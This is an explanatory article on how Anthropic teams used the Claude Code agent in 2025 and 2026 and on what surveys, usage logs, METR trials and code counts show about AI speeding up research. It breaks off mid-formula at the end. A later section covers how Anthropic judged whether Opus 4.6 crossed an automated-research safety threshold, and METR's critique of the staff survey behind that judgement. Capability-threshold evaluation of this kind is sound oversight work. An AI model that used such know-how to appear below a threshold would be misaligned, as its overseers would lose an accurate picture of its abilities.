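# How Anthropic teams use Claude Code, and what it shows about speeding up safety research

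## The 2025 report: what the teams said they did with Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude language models. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the program finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the code and tests the result, while the person watches or does something else. Anthropic released it as a research preview in February 2025 and later published *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, a collection of interviews about what ten of the company's own teams did with the tool and how much time it saved them. The PDF is undated, but the web version on Anthropic's blog is dated July 24, 2025.

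The interviews matter for AI safety because much safety research is programming. A researcher who wants to know whether a model deceives its users has to write code that runs the test, collects the answers and plots them. If coding agents make that work several times faster, safety results may come sooner, but more powerful models may too, because the people who build them also write code. The size of the speed-up is therefore important, and the interviews are early evidence about it from inside a leading AI company.

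### How a coding agent works

With an ordinary chatbot, a person has to paste the code it writes into a file, run it and report what went wrong. A coding agent does those steps itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, part of the product's manual, describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, which repeats until the task is done. For example, when asked to fix failing tests (tests are short programs that run a piece of code and check its output against the right answer), the agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. If something still fails, it uses the new error message to try again. The person can interrupt at any point.

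A language model picks each step. The software around it supplies the tools for reading files and running commands, and passes their output back to the model. All of this text accumulates in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The model performs worse as the window fills, and most of the advice in Anthropic's user guide, *Best practices*, is based on that constraint.

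The agent can work alone for much longer when the loop ends with a test that passes or fails, because it can then find and fix many of its own mistakes. Without a test, it stops when the work looks finished, and a person has to find the mistakes.

Programmers also give the agent standing instructions in a text file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads at the start of every session. Anthropic's *Claude Code* guide of April 2025 recommends including common commands, style rules, testing instructions and any odd behavior particular to the project. The file has to be short because the agent tends to ignore rules buried in a long one.

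A checkpoint is a saved state of the code that programmers can return to if the agent's work is bad. In mid-2025, Anthropic's teams made checkpoints by hand with git, the standard program for recording versions of code. Anthropic's current glossary uses the word for a built-in feature of Claude Code, which now takes a snapshot of each file before editing it. These snapshots cannot undo changes to a remote database and miss many changes the agent makes by running commands, so programmers still need git.

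A pull request is a set of code changes that someone submits for review. If the reviewer accepts the changes, they "merge", meaning they become part of the shared code. Agents have not removed the need for review. Alex Albert, Anthropic's developer relations lead, told Charter, a publication about work, that a colleague on the brand team with very little technical background used Claude Code to fix a bug in the Claude.ai website, but an engineer still had to review the fix.

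### Whom Anthropic interviewed

The ten teams are data infrastructure, product development, security engineering, inference, data science and visualization, API, growth marketing, product design, reinforcement learning (RL) engineering, and legal. Each team has a two-page chapter covering its main uses of Claude Code, the effects it noticed, and its tips for others.

Anthropic describes the interviewees as "power users", people who already used Claude Code heavily. It doesn't say how many there were or what they were asked. There was no control group of comparable people doing comparable work without the tool, and nobody counted failures. The growth marketing team was one non-technical person. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it offers the interviews partly as tips for organizations thinking of adopting it. The accounts may still be true, but heavy users talking to the maker of the product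 will remember successes more readily than failures. The few failures they admit therefore deserve more weight than the praise.

For readers interested in safety, the report's largest gap is that it has no chapter on an alignment or interpretability team. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The chapters on data science, RL engineering and inference come closest to a detailed account of research work. Other sources confirm that Anthropic's researchers used Claude Code but add little detail. Anthropic's April guide mentions researchers and data scientists using it to read and write Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that mix code, results and charts. Albert told Charter about researchers "spinning up scripts" and called the tool a "junior developer on demand".

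### The teams nearest to research

The data science and machine learning engineering teams needed to understand how Claude models were doing during training and in evaluations, and they could learn little about that from a single score rising over time. They wanted interactive dashboards, which people usually build in JavaScript or TypeScript, but they said they knew "very little" of either language, so they gave Claude Code the whole job. One result was a 5,000-line TypeScript application for inspecting model performance and training data, and its users did not need to understand the code. The team said this kind of project suits an agent because a dashboard is mostly separate from the rest of the company's code, so the agent can write it without knowing much about that code.

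The team's data scientists used to write a notebook to answer a question about a model, then throw it away. Now they had Claude Code build permanent dashboards that they could reuse on the next model. This is probably the use in the collection closest to safety research, since safety researchers also examine model behavior in bulk and look for details that a summary number leaves out.

The interviews don't discuss the risk of relying on 5,000 lines of TypeScript that the team cannot read. If the program drops some of the data or averages over the wrong group, the chart will look just as good, and someone may draw a false conclusion about a model from it. Checks such as comparing a few plotted values with the raw data could catch these errors, but Anthropic mentions none. It also gives no figure for the time the dashboards saved, though there may be no sensible figure if the team would never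 have built them by hand.

For duller work, the same teams used Claude Code "like a slot machine". Typical jobs were sorting out conflicting edits, or refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) that was too complicated for an editor's automatic replace and too small to plan as a project. They saved the state of the code, let Claude Code work alone for 30 minutes, and then either accepted the result or threw it away and started again. They advised against repairing a bad result, because starting over often worked better than correcting Claude Code's mistakes.

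A plausible explanation is that failed attempts and corrections stay in the context window, where they take up room and mislead the model. Similarly, Anthropic now advises all users to clear the session and start again after two failed corrections of the same problem. Unlike the slot machine method, this advice includes putting what the user learned from the failure into the new prompt.

The data scientists let Claude Code work alone for half an hour at a time, which was unusually long for an agent in 2025. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. In late September 2025 the 99.9th percentile was under 25 minutes, so fewer than one stretch of work in a thousand lasted half an hour. Those figures cover all interactive users, and Anthropic's own staff may well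 have differed.

The RL engineering team also works close to research. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and this team maintains the systems that generate the model's outputs efficiently and move its updated parameters between machines in a cluster. The team let Claude Code write most of the code for small and medium-sized features, such as a login mechanism for the components that transfer parameters, and steered it when it went wrong. They called this approach "try and rollback". A team member commits a checkpoint, gives Claude Code a quick prompt and lets it attempt the whole feature. If the attempt is bad, the team member returns to the checkpoint and either guides Claude Code more closely or does part of the work by hand.

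The team said Claude Code's first attempt worked about one-third of the time. This is the only success rate any team gave, and it is an estimate from memory, not a count of tasks. In debugging, the team said, Claude Code sometimes found the fault at once and added a test for it, and sometimes never understood the problem. It also put comments in odd places and organized code questionably. It often made mistakes in running commands, but these became much rarer after the team wrote the right way to run tests into its CLAUDE.md file. The team said one of the biggest changes was being able to ask for a summary of an unfamiliar part of the code, and of which functions call which, instead of reading it all.

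The inference team manages the memory system that holds information while Claude reads a prompt and writes its answer. Some of its engineers had no background in machine learning. They asked Claude Code what a model-specific function or setting did, which files called a given function, and how to write a test in Rust, a language they did not know. After writing the core of a feature themselves, they had Claude Code write the tests, including tests for unusual cases they had missed. They advised beginners to start with specific requests and check that the resulting code was right before giving Claude Code harder tasks.

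### Supervised and unsupervised work

The Claude Code team uses Claude Code to develop the product, and had the clearest rule for when to let it work unsupervised. They let it work alone on prototypes and features at the edge of the product. They switched on auto-accept mode, in which it edits files without asking permission each time, and had it write code, run tests and repeat. They came back to a solution perhaps 80% complete and finished it themselves. For the product's central logic, they gave detailed instructions and watched it work, checking the code's quality, style and structure.

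Their main example of unsupervised work was Vim mode, a set of keyboard shortcuts from an old text editor. Claude Code, working alone, wrote about 70% of the final code. But Anthropic says the feature was not a priority. The share of code is also a poor measure of the share of effort, since the remaining 30% may contain the hard parts.

The teams' advice conflicts in places. The data scientists preferred starting over to correcting the agent's work. The API team, which builds features such as web search and citations, advised treating the agent as a partner to iterate with rather than expecting a solution on the first try. RL engineering let the agent make one quick attempt, then worked with it if that failed. Each team may be right about its own tasks. A self-contained refactoring is easy to throw away, while a bug in an unfamiliar part of a large codebase may take several rounds of questions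 before anyone knows what to fix. Nobody ran the two methods on the same tasks, so the interviews don't show which works better.

The other teams used Claude Code for many kinds of work. When a cluster of servers could no longer start new jobs, data infrastructure staff gave Claude Code screenshots of their monitoring pages and followed its directions to find the cause, a shortage of network addresses, without calling a networking specialist. They also taught finance staff who could not program to describe a data task in plain text and have the agent carry it out. Security engineers pasted in planned infrastructure changes and asked whether they would regret making them. The API team asked the agent first when it needed to find which files a task involved. The growth marketer built a system that picks out weak advertisements and writes hundreds of replacements. Product designers, who used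 to send engineers specifications, changed the interface code themselves. A member of the legal team built a predictive-text app in an hour for a relative with a speech difficulty.

### Checking the time savings

Several teams gave figures for time saved. Set side by side, with the factors worked out from the times where there are any, they look like this:

| Task | Before | With Claude Code | Speed-up |
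|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a machine learning concept (inference) | 1 hour | 10–20 minutes | 3–6x |
| Tracing a production fault (security) | 10–15 minutes | about 5 minutes | 2–3x |
| Routine refactoring (data science) | no time given | no time given | 2–4x, the team's figure |
| Visual and interface changes (product design) | no time given | no time given | 2–3x, the team's figure |
| Writing ad copy (growth marketing) | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 8x |
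| Changing launch wording across the product (product design) | a week of coordination | two 30-minute calls | not comparable |

The arithmetic mostly holds up, though some of the rounding is generous. Cutting an hour to between 10 and 20 minutes saves 67% to 83%, which Anthropic reports as 80%. The reported figure is right for a lookup that takes 12 minutes and too high for one that takes 20. The last row compares unlike things, because the week is calendar time, mostly spent waiting for replies, while the hour is actual work.

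The size of a reported speedup also depends on which task is timed. In the headline of another piece on growth marketing, published in January 2026, Anthropic reported that ad creation time had fallen from 30 minutes to 30 seconds. That is a 60-fold speedup, compared with 8-fold the year before. The tool had improved in the meantime, but the starting time had also dropped from two hours to half an hour, so the two figures probably describe different tasks.

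Each figure in the table covers a single kind of task, not a whole job. The security engineers save between five and ten minutes per fault. For someone who traces two faults a week, that is at most 20 minutes out of 40 hours, or less than 1% of their working time, even though the task goes up to three times faster. Calculating the gain for a whole job would require knowing how often each task comes up, and the interviews don't include that information.

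### What one success in three is worth

The RL team's success rate allows a rough calculation of a kind that the other figures do not. In this example only the one-third is real and the times are invented for illustration. Suppose a feature takes an engineer 180 minutes by hand, and prompting the agent and checking one attempt takes 20 minutes of her time. She pays the 20 minutes whatever happens. Two times in three the attempt fails and she writes the feature herself. Her expected time is

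20 + 2/3 × 180 = 140 minutes,

which is a speed-up of 180/140, or about 1.29. Trying first pays only if the attempt costs her less than 60 minutes, because one-third of 180 is what she stands to save on average. In general, if a task takes T minutes by hand and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempt is worth making when it costs less than p × T. Even an attempt that cost nothing would leave 120 minutes of expected work, so at this success rate the speed-up cannot pass 1.5.

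The example counts a failed attempt as worthless, but the RL engineers usually went on to guide the agent through the task. If the guided version took 120 minutes, the expected time would fall to 100 minutes and the speed-up would rise to 1.8.

It is less clear that a second attempt is worthwhile. If each attempt has its own one-in-three chance, trying twice before giving up reduces the expected time to about 113 minutes. But if every failure happens because the task is beyond the model, a second attempt will fail too, and the expected time is about 153 minutes, longer than if the engineer stopped after one try. Whether restarting saves time therefore depends on why attempts fail, which she often cannot tell. Both estimates are also based on her catching every bad result in her 20 minutes of checking, and any bug she misses will take more time later.

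The one-third figure for first-attempt success is now old. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its internal users' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That success rate covers whole sessions rather than first attempts, and Claude did the grading. Still, if the first-attempt rate had also doubled, to two-thirds, the engineer's expected time would be 80 minutes and her speed-up 2.25. A small change in the success rate changes these estimates a lot, which is a reason to measure the rate rather than rely on memory.

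### From cases to averages

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) later measured how often Claude Code sessions succeeded, using a model to grade about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On the strictest measure, which required hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code, users with at least intermediate expertise in the task succeeded in 28% to 33% of sessions. On a looser measure that included partial success, the same users succeeded in 91% to 92%. The first range is close to the RL team's one-third but doesn't confirm it, because it covers whole sessions with a person steering and doesn't count good results that left no evidence in the transcript. Depending on the measure, "it worked" can describe about one session in three or nine in ten, and readers can't tell from the interviews which meaning a team had in mind.

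This hardly matters for some questions. One honestly reported case is enough to show that data scientists who knew almost no TypeScript could use an agent to build a working 5,000-line application in 2025. Interviews are good at finding such cases, including uses that survey designers would not have thought to ask about.

The interviews could not show Claude Code's average effect, however carefully Anthropic conducted them, because they were with power users. They left out, for example, an engineer who tried the tool for a week and went back to working by hand. An average would have to account for such people, as well as all the tasks people tried, the attempts they threw away, and the hours they spent checking. The staff survey that Anthropic (2025) ran that August reached a broader group of 132 engineers and researchers.

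## Staff surveys and usage logs, and how far self-reports can be trusted

Anthropic asked those 132 people how they used Claude, interviewed 53 of them at length, and analyzed 200,000 internal transcripts of Claude Code sessions. It published the results in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the best models available in August 2025, so the August figures describe work with that generation of models.

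On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. They estimated that twelve months earlier the figures had been 28% and 20%. About one in seven said Claude more than doubled their productivity. Most reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task and producing much more. But some spent much longer on tasks with Claude's help, usually because they had to debug and clean up code they had not written and did not fully understand.

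Respondents also estimated that nobody would have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. They mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. If Claude had a part in 59% of their work, and 27% of that was extra, then about 16% of their total output was extra. If a 50% gain raised that output from 100 units to 150, about 24 of the 50 added units would be work that nobody would otherwise have done. Some of it may be very useful, but on average it is probably worth less than the work people were already prioritizing.

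Most people still supervised Claude closely, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. This was the lowest of the five 20-point bands in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, so the answer doesn't distinguish people who could delegate nothing from those who could delegate almost a fifth.

The bands also make the headline productivity figure imprecise, because the top one, "more than 100%", has no upper limit and any average depends on the value assigned to it. If the one in seven respondents who chose it were counted as 200% instead of 110%, the average would rise by almost 13 points.

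### What the logs add

The transcripts don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic compared sessions from February and August 2025:

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average task difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input, average | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per session, average | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Sessions that built new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
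| Sessions for code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

An action here is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or running a command. The figures are good evidence that staff were handing over longer and harder jobs, but not that this saved time, because an agent can also take 21 actions in the wrong direction. The samples only allow comparisons of shares, so we can't tell from them whether staff built more features in total.

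Anthropic also split the August sessions by team. The Pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, used 54.6% of its sessions to build new features, and much of that was running extra experiments. The Alignment & Safety team had the largest share of front-end work (the parts of a program that users see and click on) at 7.5%, often to visualize data, with the Post-training team just behind at 7.4%. This fits the dashboards that data scientists described in the mid-2025 interviews. But more than nine-tenths of the safety team's use was for other work, and the team Anthropic singles out for running more experiments is Pre-training, which helps build the models.

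### What people delegated, and what they kept

The interviewees were fairly consistent about what they delegated to Claude. They gave it work that they could check quickly, that was separate from the rest of a project, or that bored them. They also gave it simple problems in areas they knew little about, such as Linux. They kept high-level planning and any design decision that depended on "taste" or on knowing the company. They often did small jobs themselves too. One employee rarely used Claude for anything that would take under ten minutes, and another found that explaining how the team's code worked took longer than doing the task.

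One of these rules is riskier for research than for ordinary engineering. An employee said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude". That makes sense if nobody will maintain the code, but the result of a throwaway script can end up in a paper, and a mistake in the script may change the result without causing an error message.

People need coding skills to catch Claude's mistakes, but they may lose those skills by letting Claude do the coding. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision". A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have. It took experience to see the problem. A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by programming without AI. Some staff now solve problems by hand to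 stay in practice.

Others weren't worried. One engineer admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. Another said that "getting rusty" matters only if coding returns to the way it was, which they did not expect. This may reassure engineers about their own skills, but not about supervision, because somebody still has to judge the code that the model writes. It is unclear how serious the problem is, because Anthropic recorded what people feared and did not test whether anyone had become worse at finding bugs.

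### Why the August figures may be too high

Many respondents were volunteers. Anthropic posted the survey in several Slack channels and got 68 responses. It also messaged 207 people on 20 teams directly, and 64 replied. Enthusiasts and people with strong opinions may well have been more likely to answer, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 who did. The first item on the form was the respondent's name, so employees rated their employer's product under their own names. The estimate of growth since 2024 also relies on what people remembered of their work a year earlier.

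Anthropic acknowledges all of this, and the sample was still much better than one of hand-picked power users. But a better sample does not help if nearly everyone misjudges how long their work would have taken without AI, and there is experimental evidence that people do.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude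 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers in METR's study predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when METR allowed AI. Economists and machine learning experts were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the real times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they were wrong about how AI affected their speed. Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

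The participants thought they took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor in August 2025, their true gain was almost zero.

There are good reasons to doubt that the same error applies fully to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic replied that the conditions METR blamed for the slowdown, such as large codebases full of unwritten knowledge, match the tasks its staff said they kept for themselves. They may have learned which tasks to give Claude. Becker and colleagues also warned against generalizing, and said their results were consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. A data scientist who has Claude write TypeScript is in roughly that position.

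But when METR's trial allowed AI, the developers could also choose whether to use it, and they worked without it in about one in six of the recorded tasks. They were still slower with AI allowed, and previous experience with Cursor made little difference. Anthropic's reply works only if its staff are better than these developers at telling when AI helps. They may be after a year of heavy use, but their own survey answers can't establish that. Even people who choose their tasks well can misjudge how much time they save.

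### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

The models in the first trial were soon out of date, so METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They used the latest tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR called the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

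Some developers refused to take part, even though METR paid them $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing. The first trial had paid $150, and the lower rate probably also deterred some people. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks excludes the cases in which AI helps most, so the measured speed-up is too low. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

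The time spent on a task had become hard to measure, because a developer who sets an agent to work on it may do something else while waiting. If two tasks overlap for two hours, they take four hours of task time but only two hours of the developer's day, and it is not obvious how much to count toward each. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its own data only very weak evidence of how much.

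### The 2026 surveys

Meanwhile, the self-reports were rising quickly. Anthropic publishes them in system cards, the documents on abilities and safety tests that accompany its models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff. Their estimates of their own productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. With so few people, one answer can change the mean a lot. If only one person answered 700%, the other fifteen averaged about 115%. Anthropic had deliberately included people outside its usual group of power users, and says this is why the results were more modest than in its earlier surveys.

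Anthropic ran the survey mainly to find out whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, rather than to measure productivity. Its safety policy imposes extra requirements on a model that can. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on the 16 survey answers to decide. Eleven people thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher even with three months of work on the surrounding tools, three thought it likely with that work, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted the five who thought it likely or already possible to clarify their views, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the policy's threshold.

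Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The most detailed criticism is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). METR had seen the questions, which Anthropic had not made public. The lowest option for the key question was "<50%", so staff who put the chance at 40% gave the same answer as staff who put it at zero. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out or in" the stricter safety level, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could lead people to understate the model's capabilities, as could the follow-up conversations, which Anthropic held only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw summaries of those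 conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question during the follow-up. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no", and expected the company to correct it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research.

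METR feared that staff might underrate the model here because they know a "yes" could bring stricter safety rules. This is the opposite of the bias in its trial. Staff may also overestimate the model's help when they estimate their own speed-up, so discounting every answer would not correct both biases.

The largest figure came two months later, with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations. In the April 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that technical staff put their productivity at about 4 times what it would be without AI. This is a geometric mean, which is less affected by very high answers than an ordinary mean is. Answers of 2x, 2x and 16x, for example, have an ordinary mean of 6.7x and a geometric mean of 4x. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the 152% for Opus 4.6, which appears to be an ordinary mean.

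The system card did not give the wording of the question, and the meaning of the answer depends heavily on it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists several possible meanings. Staff might have meant that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Or they might have meant that AI was worth as much to them as doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The second claim is much stronger, since people took on many of last week's tasks only because AI made them quick to do.

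*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic included a longer account of a staff survey on Mythos Preview in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7. In May, METR described the source of the Mythos figure as a Slack poll of 130 people. That is a far better sample size than 16, but a Slack poll still includes only those who choose to answer.

If staff overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in METR's trial, the 4x would shrink to about 2.7x, and the median for Opus 4.6 would shrink from 2x to about 1.3x. An error of that size would not account for all of the speedup reported in 2026, but nobody has measured the error for these models. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company looked into these claims, it found that the contributions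 were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, half of whom regularly used Claude Code, about the speed and value of their work. A researcher who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of two days has gained a lot of speed, but little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The median reported gain was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x on three differently worded questions about value. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have been answering about speed, and recommends that AI companies ask about value instead, preferably by questioning managers.

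METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. Anthropic's figure of 1.5x for August 2025 falls between the two. This agreement is some evidence that Anthropic's staff don't overstate their gains more than other people do, but both groups could share the same misperception. METR's sample was also weak, since only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

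METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR tentatively guesses that knowing about the 2025 trial made their estimates more accurate, though they may have overcorrected, or their work may be different. METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

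## From more code to faster research: output counts, models and an outside assessment

Anthropic can count the code its staff merge, and an outside group can check how fast its models improve. Neither measure depends on how productive the staff feel. It is hard to infer the pace of model improvement from the amount of code, because a company can merge eight times as much code without doing research eight times as fast.

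If a researcher spends half her week coding and AI makes her four times as fast at it (both numbers are invented), the same week's work takes her 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of a week. Her researcher uplift, the speed-up of her job as a whole, is therefore 1.6. The number of lines she merges could rise by more or less than fourfold, depending on what she does with the time she saves and how wordy the AI's code is. The overall R&D speed-up, which is how much faster AI progress itself goes, will probably be less than 1.6, because her experiments still have to wait for computing power ("compute").

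### Anthropic's code counts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as they used to.

Accounts differ on which period "used to" refers to. The introduction to Anthropic's article compares 2026 with 2021–2025, the body compares it with 2024, and Fortune (2026) wrote "before 2025". The best baseline is 2024, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to climb in 2025. The 8x figure is a mean over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, including people who build products, so a typical researcher's output may have grown by more or less than that.

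Claude's true share of the code is probably higher than 80%. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge, and people surely don't write more by hand now than they did before they had coding agents. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it can't trace all of Claude's code, and that the remainder includes files that other programs generate. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

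Anthropic warns that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have paid someone to spend four years on them. More code also means more to check, and Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck.

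The article also reports a 52x speed-up on a single coding task, which is easy to mistake for a productivity gain. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results show that Claude has become extremely good at one well-defined kind of work, but Anthropic says the 52x figure is not a real-world training speed-up.

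### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share was 26%, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. "Leads" is AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

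The share that Claude led had been under 1% in February, six months earlier. That is a very fast rise, though part of it may come from where the threshold for AL4 is set. If many tasks were already just below it in February, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all past it at about the same time.

Claude also did much of the rating. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. If the grading was lenient, 26% is too high. But constant leniency would not easily explain a rise from under 1%, so the trend is more believable than the 26% figure. Neither measures speed, because a task that Claude leads might take as long as it did before.

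### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to work out how much researcher uplift lies behind the eightfold rise in code. He used a production function, an economist's formula for how much output comes from given amounts of different inputs. The inputs here are code and everything else a researcher does. In the simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas,

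research output = code^β × other work^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor M and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises by M^β. Kwa set β at one half, which gives an uplift of 8^0.5 = 2.83.

This formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can replace other work. It might not replace other work at all, in which case a researcher with ten finished experiments and no time to think about them is no better off than before. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula, in which coding can be a good or bad substitute for the rest of the job, and got nearly the same answer.

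The answer is stable because the eightfold rise already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If extra code were of little use without more thinking, they would have moved hours from coding to thinking. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, and the hours this freed would have gone into the thinking. If code could easily replace other work, they would have spent most of the week on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would have been enough. The uplift comes out nearly the same:

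| How well coding replaces other work (elasticity of substitution) | Coding speed-up needed for 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly (0.5) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately (1, Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Well (2) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

This is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If the true rise in useful code were 2.7-fold, the same three cases would give uplifts of about 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5.

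The result depends much more on β, whose value Kwa based on what the people he asked found reasonable. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the uplift falls to 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it rises to 4.3. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. This is not a safe assumption, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Kwa also suspects that people spend more time on code now because writing it has become more fun.

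### Wordy code and code of little value

In the model, a line of code from 2026 is worth the same as a line from 2024. The METR trial offers a rough check on this, because ten of its developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of about 2.1. In a variant of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

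He doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, output per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters, and he doesn't find the newer models much wordier than the older ones. But he concedes that code could become more bloated once people are too busy to read it.

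A second discount is for code that works but adds little. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Nate Rush, a co-author of the METR trial, thinks the two discounts together could defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the amount of useful code has grown by a factor of about 2.7, and the uplift is about 1.6.

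Kwa's central guess is 2.5 from coding agents alone. He points out that AI may also help with the rest of the job. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Both Rush's discounts and the assumption that most of the new code is worth having are guesses, and only Anthropic has the data to test them.

### From researchers to the whole company

Even a large uplift for researchers speeds up AI progress by less, because they need compute to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on the 4x survey answer, has suggested a rough formula in which research output depends on labor to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45. If AI speeds up the researchers and compute stays the same, the overall speed-up is the uplift to the power 0.55:

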